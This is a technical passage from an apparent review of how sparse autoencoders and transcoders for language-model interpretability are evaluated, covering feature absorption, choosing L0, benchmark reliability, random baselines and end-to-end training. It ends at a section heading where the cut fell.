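Worse features can also produce a better curve. Suppose two features, f₁ and f₂, have perpendicular directions of length one. Half of the activations are f₁ alone, half are f₁ + f₂, and the SAE can use only one feature per token.

With the true dictionary, the SAE reconstructs the first kind of activation perfectly. For the second kind, it has to drop one of the two features, which leaves a squared error of 1. The average error is therefore 0.5. If we replace f₂ in the dictionary with the blend (f₁ + f₂)/√2, one feature is enough for either kind of activation, and the error is zero.

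| Dictionary | Average active features | Average squared error | Average sum of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ and f₂, one active at a time | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| f₁ and f₂, both allowed | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| f₁ and the blend | 1 | 0 | 1.21 |

If the SAE can use both features at once, the true dictionary's error falls to zero, but it needs more active features than the blended dictionary and incurs a larger sparsity penalty. The blended dictionary is still better on a plot of error against L0.

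In an example from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), f₁ is "mammal" and f₂ is "pig". The blend is active on pigs, and the other feature is active on mammals that aren't pigs. A researcher who looks at the latter will probably label it "mammal" and then miss every pig. This failure is called *feature absorption*. It is hard to notice because the feature works as labelled on most inputs and fails on a set that looks arbitrary.

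According to *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, absorption can happen even when one feature sometimes occurs without the other, depending on how strong the sparsity penalty is. If the strengths of the two features vary, the absorbed feature sometimes fires weakly instead of not at all.

### When L0 is too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that ordinary correlations between features are enough to spoil a dictionary when the SAE has too few active features to work with. A small calculation shows why. Suppose the SAE uses feature 1 for a token and has no place left for feature 0, which is present at strength 1 on 80% of such tokens. If the direction for feature 1 contains nothing of feature 0, the average squared error from leaving feature 0 out is 0.8. If it contains an amount m of feature 0, the average error is

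0.8(1 − m)² + 0.2m²

This is lowest at m = 0.8, where it equals 0.16. Minimising squared error therefore tilts feature 1 towards the features that tend to occur with it. If the SAE's offset already includes the average amount of feature 0, a feature that seldom occurs with feature 0 instead lowers the error by subtracting some of it.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observed both effects in a toy model with five features, each present 40% of the time, so that two were present on average. Feature 0 was correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned the true features. An SAE with an L0 of 1.8 started from the true features but moved away from them. Its directions for the other four features each picked up some of feature 0, or a negative amount of it when the correlation was negative. Negative correlations are everywhere in language, as the researchers point out, so a feature for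 French poetry might contain a meaningless negative component of a feature for Harry Potter.

In a larger toy model, with 50 features of which 11 were present on average, a trained SAE with an L0 of 5 had an MSE of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had an MSE of 4.88 at the same L0. With an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as those built from the true features, although their features bore little resemblance to the true ones. Blending affected every feature in the trained SAE at an L0 of 5. Too high an L0 also led to blended features, but many correct ones survived.

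Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the curve of error against L0 isn't a sound way to compare SAEs. A training method that found exactly the right features would look worse on this curve than existing methods wherever L0 was too low.

That argument is convincing where it applies, but it has limits. In the toy model, the trained SAE and the true dictionary were identical at an L0 of 11, so the curve is misleading only below the correct value. The toy SAE also had exactly as many features as the data contained, which is unlikely for a real one. And a "correct L0" exists only if activations are sums of separate directions. If many concepts lie on curves, as Bhalla and colleagues found for days of the week and temperature, the number of active features depends partly on how the SAE divides each curve.

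For real language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect test. A clean feature direction should have almost no overlap with most activations, since most don't contain that feature, while a direction that blends many features will overlap with many activations. So they compute the dot product of every feature direction with a large sample of activations, sort the results, and record the value at a fixed rank, such as about halfway down the list. In the toy model, this value was lowest at the true L0.

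They then trained SAEs with about 33,000 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models the value rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. Across more than 100 classification tasks, the features were also most useful for recognising labelled concepts at about that L0. The test is less clear above 200. In one layer of Gemma, the value stayed low over a wide range of L0, and its minimum fell within that range instead of at the point where the steep rise began. At an L0 of 750, some features seemed cleaner and others more blended, which suggests that no single L0 suits them all.

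Most published dictionaries have well under 200 active features per token. The Qwen-Scope SAEs have 50 or 100, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in a quick search of public SAEs that values under 100 are very common. If their test is right, many of the features researchers study are blended, and training those SAEs longer or comparing their reconstruction errors would not reveal it.

### One active feature and an unlimited dictionary

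The extreme case of low error at low L0 is the enormous dictionary mentioned earlier, which has a separate feature for every activation. Karvonen and colleagues cite it as a reason not to trust the curve, because such a dictionary would score perfectly without explaining anything. Two tokens in Arabic script would have separate features, and the coefficients would not show that the tokens had anything in common. Labeling the features would mean labeling every activation the model had ever produced.

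Error is also zero at the opposite end of the curve, where the dictionary is the coordinate axes and nearly every feature is active. An interpretable dictionary has to lie between these extremes, and neither error nor L0 measures how close it is to the first one. Dictionary size gives some indication. K-means, which always uses one feature per input, approaches the first extreme as the number of clusters grows. Even modestly sized SAEs move toward it when they cover a curved concept with many narrow features.

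### Better reconstruction from PCA, better concepts from NMF

The same tension appears in the older matrix methods. Fel and colleagues compared three of them on image classifiers, using ten classes of images with 16,000 images each. These are the results for one of the networks, ResNet-50:

| Method | Relative error (lower is better) | Share of coefficients that are zero | Instability (lower is better) |
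|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

Instability here is how much the directions change when the method runs on a different part of the data. PCA also had the lowest error in the other two networks, and NMF was again close behind. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no set of k directions can reconstruct the data with a smaller squared error than PCA's, so PCA's lower error is not evidence that its directions match concepts.

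PCA can reconstruct activations with less error than NMF but give a feature that is harder to interpret. Suppose half the activations are (2, 0) and half are (0, 2). After subtracting the mean, (1, 1), PCA can reconstruct all of them perfectly using one direction, which points from one kind of activation to the other. However, this feature represents the contrast between the two kinds, not either kind separately. NMF can't use negative coefficients, so with one feature it misses half of the activations' total squared length. With two features, it recovers the two kinds separately.

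Fel and colleagues describe NMF's concepts as particularly interpretable and show examples for a rabbit class, but they don't test readability themselves. They rely on earlier studies with human participants for that.

In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested usefulness more directly, on text classifiers. They hold that a good explanation of a model should help someone predict what the model will do, which they call simulatability. In their experiment, a simulator first reads a description of the task and of the concepts that matter most for each class. It then studies some example texts together with the classifier's answers and the concepts behind each answer. Finally, it predicts the classifier's answers on new texts without seeing any explanation, because an explanation could give the answer away. The score is the share of correct predictions.

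Human participants would have been too expensive at this scale, so Poché and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, as the simulator. The experiments covered 24,560 settings, with tasks such as identifying someone's profession from a short biography or the sentiment of a film review. Scores are comparable only within one setting, so the researchers ranked the methods in each setting and combined the rankings as votes.

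NMF was the best method overall. Singular value decomposition, which is essentially PCA without subtracting the mean, scored higher on several other metrics, but its concepts were less useful for predicting the classifier. This is better evidence than a few attractive examples, since the simulator needed more than a plausible-sounding concept to do well. However, the simulator was a language model, so the results may not hold for human readers, and two of the classifiers needed extra training to make their activations positive before NMF could work on them. The experiments also cover only the last stage of classifiers with a handful of classes, where a few concepts may be enough, so they don't establish that NMF would beat an SAE in the middle of a large language model.

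### Testing SAEs on more than error

For SAEs, the broadest comparison of this kind is SAEBench. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. The SAEs came from middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Each one went through eight tests:

| Test | What happens in it |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Reconstructions replace the original activations, as described above |
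| Automated interpretability | A language model describes a feature, then uses the description to predict which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | A simple classifier tries to recognise a concept from the one or few most relevant features |
| Absorption | The test looks for features such as "starts with S" that fail on some words because other features cover them |
| RAVEL | Changing feature values should make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language |
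| Unlearning | Suppressing biology features should remove the model's knowledge of biology and leave the rest |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Removing a few features should stop a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Removing the features for one class should leave classifiers for other classes intact |

At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs had the best loss recovered and standard ReLU SAEs the worst. Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of the seven designs. They are trained on several reconstructions at once, where the first uses only a small initial part of the dictionary and each later one uses more of it. The small part has to reconstruct activations for pigs as well as other mammals, so it is less likely to leave pigs out. Matryoshka SAEs still did best on five of the eight tests over the usual range of L0.

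The standard ReLU SAEs were a second exception. They had the worst reconstructions, but the largest ones, with an L0 above 200, were the best at detecting a concept from a single feature.

The clearest sign of a conflict came from increasing dictionary size from 4,000 to 65,000. Loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved for every design. Absorption got worse for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and most designs also did worse on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries split concepts into narrower pieces. Each piece is easy to describe, which would explain the interpretability scores, but a researcher must collect all the pieces to find or remove the whole concept.

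They conclude that a good curve of error against L0 is necessary but not sufficient. Small improvements in the curve don't reliably carry over to the other tests. Reconstruction may still have some bearing on usefulness, since ReLU SAEs also did worse than the other designs on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP.

### How reliable are the other tests?

The case against relying on reconstruction error depends on the other tests being trustworthy. Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, examined six of them in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) and found problems with most. The six included sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

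He first ran every test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. From the spread of the scores, he calculated how much two SAEs' scores must differ for one run of each to be enough to distinguish them. For sae-probes with five features, the required difference was 0.008, on a score of 0.80. For TPP with 50 features removed, it was 0.083, almost as large as the score of 0.094.

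Chanin then followed SAEs through training. With 500 features removed, SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, so by these scores an untrained SAE would be better than a trained one. He also trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, with three seeds each. Only seven of the 34 measures he checked could distinguish the variants with confidence. Four of the seven were measures of reconstruction, two were versions of sae-probes, and the last was part of RAVEL. On many of the other measures, a different variant scored best with each seed.

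MSE separated the SAEs more cleanly than any other test, which helps anyone trying to detect small improvements. But a precise measure can still measure the wrong thing, as the toy models with low L0 showed. Chanin needed data with known features to check validity as well as precision.

These came from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark built for the purpose. Its artificial activations have 768 dimensions and combine 16,384 known features, many of them in hierarchies like mammal and pig. The SAEs have only 4,096 features, because real SAEs probably also have fewer features than a model represents. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations and checked whether the ones whose directions best matched the true features also scored best on the tests.

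Sparse probing passed, with rank correlations mostly between 0.5 and 0.9 where the test concerned features that the SAE could have learned. But it barely separated the SAEs on the easiest tasks, where nearly all of them scored above 0.99 using 16 features, although their agreement with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP at its usual setting had no correlation with that agreement. SCR at its usual setting ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, and with 500 features removed, better dictionaries got lower scores. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using TPP and SCR.

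This weakens part of SAEBench's case for Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR and TPP are two of the five tests on which they did best. It doesn't overturn the case, because sparse probing and RAVEL also favoured them, and Chanin did not audit the absorption test, which he regards as a check for one specific failure.

*SynthSAEBench* also provides supporting evidence that doesn't depend on any of these tests. Among the designs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on its artificial data, Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best but had poor explained variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time and subtract each from the activation before choosing the next, had the highest explained variance but recovered the features poorly. Packing the features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, led Matching Pursuit SAEs to explain even more variance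 but recover the features less well, because they used accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error.

Because the true features are known, this is the strongest evidence that ranking designs by error can be wrong. It is also evidence about artificial data, in which every feature is a direction by construction. Even there, no design came close to perfect. The best SAEs reached an F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting when a true feature was present, where 1 is perfect, while simple classifiers trained with the right answers reached 0.97. (F1 combines how many of a feature's occurrences the SAE catches with how many of its detections are correct.)

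### Choosing L0

Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise between their tests, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results point to 200 or somewhat more. Both groups worked on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, so the difference isn't due to the model.

Karvonen and colleagues found that a low L0 often helps human interpretability, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect it to make nearly every feature blended and harder to interpret. Both could be right, because automated interpretability methods test whether a description predicts when a feature is active, while blending affects the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. A feature could fire only on French poetry and still have a direction that contains a little of many other concepts. Nobody has yet tested this explanation.

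If it holds, the best L0 depends on the use. Someone who mainly wants to read what is present in a text can accept a low L0 and benefit from the shorter list. Someone who wants to steer a model or remove a concept should prefer a higher L0, because they use the direction itself. For detecting a concept, a higher L0 catches more of a feature's occurrences in the artificial data but also produces more false alarms.

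Researchers training SAEs should train several, with L0 values covering at least the range from 20 to 200 that Karvonen and colleagues suggest, and higher values if the score on the overlap test is still falling at 200. Comparisons between designs should use the same L0, because many test scores rise or fall with it, and more than one seed when the differences are small. Researchers who use a published dictionary can't change how it was trained, but Gemma Scope and similar collections often include dictionaries with several L0 values for the same layer. Repeating an analysis with a second dictionary takes little extra work and can show whether a feature, and the conclusion drawn from it, depends on L0.

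## Does a low error show that the model uses these features?

A low error shows that a dictionary is sufficient to rebuild the activations, but not that the model computes with the dictionary's features. Splicing the reconstructions into the model doesn't show this either. Suppose texts about cats produce the activation (2, 0), texts about dogs produce (0, 2), and the later layers use only the sum of the two coordinates. A dictionary with a "cat" direction and a "dog" direction rebuilds both activations exactly, so splicing in the reconstructions changes nothing. But the later layers receive 2 in either case, so the model's answer can't depend on which animal the text was about, and it would be wrong to explain the answer by the active "cat" feature.

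Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which help explain their statistical structure, from features of the model, which the model's own computations use. It argues that methods which decompose one layer's activations in isolation are likely to find features of the activations. In the comments, its author agreed that this argument isn't conclusive.

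### Many dictionaries rebuild the same activations

Write D for the matrix whose columns are the feature directions and c for the coefficients, so that the reconstruction is Dc. For any invertible matrix M,

Dc = (DM)(M⁻¹c)

The dictionary DM, with coefficients M⁻¹c, therefore gives exactly the same reconstruction, so a researcher can't use the error to choose between D and DM. Sparsity can sometimes distinguish them. If every activation lies along one of two directions, the dictionary containing those directions needs one active feature per token, while most others need two.

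When there are more features than dimensions, whether another equally sparse combination of features could give the same activation depends on how much the feature directions overlap. The *coherence* μ of a dictionary is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of its features. By a standard result in sparse coding, if fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) features combine to give an activation exactly, every other combination that does so needs more features. But for m features in n dimensions, with m > n, μ is at least √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))). A dictionary of 73,728 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B therefore has a coherence of at least 0.0205, so the guarantee covers at most 24 active features.

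Real dictionaries will have a higher coherence than this minimum. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, describes high coherence as probably unavoidable in language models, partly because their features are correlated. Losing the guarantee doesn't prove that the features are ambiguous. But the guarantee also assumes the dictionary is known, while an SAE has to learn it.

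Researchers can train an SAE twice and compare the results. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data must give approximately the same dictionary and coefficients, apart from the order and sign of the features. It cites evidence that the coefficients often differ between runs even where the dictionaries are fairly stable. Dictionaries can differ too, as in the instability that Delisle and Tan traced to PC1. Agreement between runs wouldn't show that the model uses the features either, because PCA with enough data returns the same directions every time, whether or not the model uses them.

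One proposed solution, described in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, is to fine-tune the language model together with its SAE while forcing the feature directions to be at right angles. Each activation then has a unique description, but that description applies to the fine-tuned model, not the original.

### What reconstruction does during training

Even if reconstruction doesn't identify a unique dictionary, it may still help training. In *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, Oursland (2026) argues that it mainly stops features from dying or duplicating one another. A feature that never fires leaves some inputs badly reconstructed, so reviving it would lower the error. Two identical features reconstruct no better than one, so the sparsity penalty suppresses the copy.

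Oursland tested this by removing the decoder. The new objective rewards having at least one feature close to each input, and separate penalties discourage constant and correlated features. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, all 64 features died without the penalties. The penalty on constant features kept them alive but left them nearly identical, and adding the penalty on correlation cut the redundancy by a factor of 64. A simple classifier recognised 93.4% of digits from these features and 90.3% from those of a standard sparse autoencoder (SAE), even though the SAE had less than a fifth of the reconstruction error.

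That is a small experiment on images, and features that are good for recognising digits may not describe what happens inside a model. The two penalties also don't do everything that reconstruction does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the reconstruction term prevents the encoder from producing sparse labels that fail to preserve the activation.

### SAEs with random parts

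*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well SAEs score when some of their parts aren't set by training. It began with artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. The SAEs had the correct dictionary size and L0. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9%, almost all among the most common.

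An explained variance of 71% isn't especially good here, because the data contained no noise, so the true features with the right coefficients would explain all the variance. The researchers also tested the four designs on *SynthSAEBench*, the artificial benchmark from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, at two values of L0. Ranking these eight SAEs by explained variance gave almost the same order as ranking them by how well they recovered the true features. But explained variance was still a loose guide, since three SAEs explained 89–90% of the variance while their average agreement with the true directions ranged from 0.49 to 0.64. Matryoshka SAEs came last, although they had recovered the features best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own tests, so the ranking probably depends on how the SAEs are trained.

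For real activations, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions are random and never change. Only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights are random and never change. Training sets only the thresholds and the decoder.

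They trained each version on 500 million tokens. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Version | Explained variance | Concept recognition, one feature | Concept recognition, five features | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
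| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted SAEs match trained ones and that current metrics aren't enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They describe this as a criticism of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training the three restricted versions alongside any new design and examining the gap between them and the new design on each metric separately.

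"Match" overstates how well the restricted SAEs reconstruct. The soft-frozen SAE left 21.5% of the variance unexplained and the trained one 14.8%, so its error was 45% larger. With the decoder fully frozen, the error was almost three times as large. Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at recognising concepts from one feature in 21 comparisons, and at causal editing in 20. Reconstruction therefore separated trained SAEs from restricted ones more reliably than the other two tests. The paper's headline comparison also uses the best restricted version for each test. The frozen decoder comes close on concept recognition and the soft-frozen one on causal editing, but no single version comes close on every test.

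The soft-frozen dictionary is also less random than its name suggests, because training can put a good deal of learned information into each direction. If w is a feature's starting direction and y is any direction at right angles to it, the constraint allows the feature to become 0.8w + 0.6y, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with y. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of 0.31 with y, explained variance fell to 0.691, while the causal editing score fell only to 0.681.

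The high interpretability score is also simple to explain, because it depends only on when features are active, which the soft-frozen SAE's encoder was free to learn. Freezing the encoder is the more relevant test. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. Still, some random encoder directions respond to describable patterns, which is a useful warning.

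The causal editing results show that SAEs can score alike because a test detects very little. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and recognised concepts at chance, but it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Half of the score is for leaving other facts unchanged, so an edit that does nothing can score about 0.5. All the SAEs tested on that layer, trained or restricted, scored between 0.48 and 0.54, which shows only that none of them edited the model well.

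### SAEs on models that have learned nothing

Another baseline randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models before training, and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector for every token, so that no word had a consistent representation.

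In many settings, SAEs on the randomised models had reconstruction and interpretability scores close to those on the trained models, while the control did much worse. The gap in interpretability between trained and randomised models was clearest in the smallest models. Loss recovered was uninformative because a randomised model predicts text badly with or without reconstructions.

Good reconstruction is possible here because an untrained layer can preserve sparse structure that is already in the text. If an input x is a sparse combination Dz, multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives

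Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The output has the same sparse coefficients z and a new set of directions, WD, which an SAE can learn. Heap and colleagues suggest this is one possible cause. In toy experiments, they also found signs that random networks with nonlinear layers can make their inputs look sparser. They do not settle which effect matters more.

SAEs with similar explained variance may still differ in how much content they reconstruct. In Delisle and Tan's tests, the first principal component dominated the middle layers of trained Pythia-160M but not those of untrained versions. At the same explained variance, an SAE on the untrained model could therefore be reconstructing much more of the content.

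Heap and colleagues did distinguish trained models from randomised ones by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. It stayed low in randomised models, where most features responded to one token or a handful of them.

### What a tie with a random baseline means

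Several replies in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* blame the evaluation for the result of Heap and colleagues. A feature that fires on a single token is the easiest kind to describe and predict, so a dictionary full of such features gets a high interpretability score. One reply adds that Bricken and colleagues had already trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights and found many single-token features, but could make little sense of the others. Another reply mentions a feature that tracks position in the text, which its writer wouldn't expect to find in a random model.

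These replies are largely right, and Heap and colleagues mostly agree with them. Their paper was originally called *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, and the current title emphasizes the metrics. If trained and random dictionaries are equally likely to pass a test, passing it is not evidence for or against a dictionary being meaningful. Chanin's finding that several SAEBench metrics are noisy or invalid makes tied scores even less surprising.

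But the replies don't show that good reconstruction and readable features prove an SAE has found what the model learned. A researcher who cited them as proof now needs other evidence, some of which may come from applications. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at controlling a model's output, contrary to an earlier benchmark. But steering with a direction can change the output even if the model doesn't use that direction when it runs without steering.

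### Finding a direction and finding its effect

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) examined both kinds of influence in a toy model that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions. The model kept 22 of the features during training and dropped the other 10. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 features on the model's activations and matched each of the 22 true features to the SAE feature with the closest direction. A true feature counted as recovered if the absolute cosine similarity with its match was at least 0.90.

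Bal then ablated and steered each matched SAE feature. Ablation sets the SAE feature's coefficient to zero when the true feature is present, to see whether the model's output for that feature drops. Steering forces the SAE feature on when the true feature is absent. Bal calls a match "causally inert" if the SAE feature never fires when the true feature is present, because ablation then has nothing to remove.

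Reconstruction error was a poor guide to recovery. An SAE with 4 active features recovered all 22 features, while an SAE with 13 recovered only 11% of them on average over three seeds, even though its error was about 1/34 as large. The activations have only 8 dimensions, so 13 active features can reconstruct them in infinitely many ways, and sparsity no longer narrows down the possible solutions.

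According to the abstract, up to 77% of the recovered features in a poor SAE were causally inert. That figure needs correcting. It refers to 17 of the 22 matches in the SAE with 13 active features, and most of those matches fell below the 0.90 threshold, so they weren't recovered features at all. Bal later retrained both SAEs under stricter controls and repeated the audit:

| SAE | Recovered, of 22 | Recovered but inert |
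|---|---|---|
| 4 active features | 22 | 2 |
| 13 active features | 18 | 3 |

The second SAE recovered about 2 features in the first experiment and 18 in the second, which shows how much results can vary between such small experiments.

All five inert matches had the same cause. The toy model stores some features in pairs that point in opposite directions. For one such pair, features 1 and 8, the same SAE feature was the closest match to both. It pointed along feature 1, and its similarity to feature 8 was 0.9997 ignoring the sign. It fired on every input with feature 1 but, because SAE coefficients can't be negative, on none with feature 8. Giving it a negative coefficient by hand raised the model's output for feature 8 with little effect on anything else, so the direction could be used to steer feature 8 even though the SAE feature never detected it.

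Requiring the similarity to be positive would have excluded all five matches, so the audit mostly shows a flaw in this way of counting matches. Bal also tested only the closest match, and another SAE feature may have responded to feature 8. Even so, the decoder direction doesn't determine when the encoder makes a feature fire.

Bal also audited a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using prompts for 83 concepts. With the threshold lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts matched an SAE feature, and one of those seven features never fired on its concept. Ablating a matched feature typically changed the scores of its own concept's tokens 1.6 times as much as those of other concepts' tokens. For the better toy SAE, the ratio was over a hundred. One SAE feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Seven matches are too few to estimate a failure rate, and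 the concept directions were estimated from a few prompts.

### When the extractor imitates a computation

A *transcoder*, a relative of the SAE, reads a layer's input and predicts its output. It is supposed to show how the layer computes that output, so using it this way assumes that the layer works by the same method. Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Anthropic) that low error is therefore riskier to rely on for a transcoder than for an SAE. An SAE with understandable features that explain the activations is a valid account of what the activations contain. But a transcoder can have understandable features and a low error while reaching the right output by a different method from the model's, much as two sorting algorithms can return the same list.

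Olah's example is a layer that computes the absolute value of each coordinate. Two ReLU neurons per coordinate do this exactly:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs finds this solution. Olah then set 5% of the inputs to the same point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned an extra feature that responded to p as a whole and produced the entire output for it, and its features for the first three coordinates stopped firing on p. The transcoder had memorised p, even though the layer itself treats p like any other input.

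The sparsity penalty causes this because the correct method needs three active features for p, while memorising p needs only one. The effect grew with the product of p's frequency and the penalty's strength.

A simplified version shows how the substitute can fail on other inputs. Consider only the first three coordinates, leave negative values aside, and suppose the transcoder has these features:

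- ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which adds its value to all three outputs
- ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), which adds its value to the first output, and two similar features for the other outputs

For (1, 1, 1), only the memorising feature is active, and the transcoder correctly returns (1, 1, 1). Its output is also correct for inputs with a single nonzero coordinate. But for (1, 1, 0), every feature is zero, so the transcoder returns (0, 0, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). If two coordinates are rarely active together in the training data, this mistake hardly affects the average error.

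Small changes to the input reveal the difference even at p. If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.1, the layer returns (1.1, 1, 1), while the transcoder returns (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). The Jacobian, taken here from the layer's inputs to its outputs, records exactly this. Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians:

‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²

where the squared length is the sum of the squared entries. Computing whole Jacobians would be very expensive for a real model, but multiplying both by random vectors and comparing the results gives the same penalty on average at much lower cost. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorising feature, though it left the features for the first three coordinates slightly off.

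A transcoder can partly get around this test by using features with large weights and very negative offsets. Such a feature barely activates, so it adds little to the sparsity penalty, but it can still change the Jacobian a lot. A perfect match also may not be desirable. If a layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one large component for the active feature and nine small ones left over from superposition. A good explanation should ignore the small ones. Olah presents all of this as preliminary and low-confidence. The note also suggests that real transcoders may diverge from the layer's method less than one might fear, because each has to predict the layer's true output after a single nonlinear step, which leaves limited room for a different method.

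## What can be done about the error that remains?

Ordinary SAE training penalises an error that the later layers ignore as heavily as one that changes the model's answer. One remedy is to train on the answers themselves. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, splice each reconstruction into the model during training, run the remaining layers, and minimise

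KL divergence from the original predictions + λ(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ)

The language model's weights stay fixed, so training updates only the SAE. The loss has no term for the distance between a and â. Braun and colleagues call the result an end-to-end SAE.

In the earlier model, cat texts are at (2, 0) and dog texts are at (0, 2), and the later layers use only the sum of the two coordinates. An end-to-end SAE can reconstruct both as (1, 1) with a single "animal" feature. The squared error is 2 on every token, but the predictions stay the same, and the explanation leaves out a distinction that the model doesn't use.

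### Right answers by another route

The same freedom can make an explanation misleading. Suppose two neurons in later layers influence the prediction in the same way, but one takes its input from the first coordinate and the other from the third, which is always zero in the texts under study. An SAE could replace (2, 0, 0) with (0, 0, 2) and leave the prediction unchanged, but the explanation would then describe a path through the second neuron that the model never uses on these texts.

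To make this less likely, Braun and colleagues trained a second version with an extra loss term: the squared difference between the spliced and the original activations, summed over all later layers. In the example, the residual stream would carry the misplaced 2 into later layers, so this term would penalise it.

They compared both versions with ordinary SAEs midway through GPT-2 small, choosing SAEs that did similar damage when spliced in:

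| SAE | Active features per token | Features in use | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later-layer term | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAE needed only 40% as many active features as the ordinary one. With equal numbers of active features, both end-to-end versions raised the loss less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did. Giving the ordinary SAEs a larger dictionary or twice the training data didn't noticeably narrow the gap.

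The plain end-to-end SAE achieved this with much larger errors at its own layer and every later one, so the spliced model reached similar predictions through different activations. Its features also changed a good deal from one random seed to another. Several quite different dictionaries therefore preserve the predictions equally well, which makes it hard to regard the features in any one of them as the model's own.

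The later-layer term removed most of these problems. Activations in the later layers were about as close to the originals as with an ordinary SAE, and different seeds gave similar features. The error at the SAE's own layer stayed higher than the ordinary SAE's, as intended. Braun and colleagues found one direction that the ordinary SAE reconstructed accurately and this version left out, but that direction had little effect on the predictions. Automated interpretability scores were no lower than for ordinary SAEs with a similar number of active features.

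A high MSE isn't always a fault. For an end-to-end SAE, the error at later layers is more informative because it helps distinguish information the model doesn't use from information the SAE has rerouted.

### A short fine-tune instead

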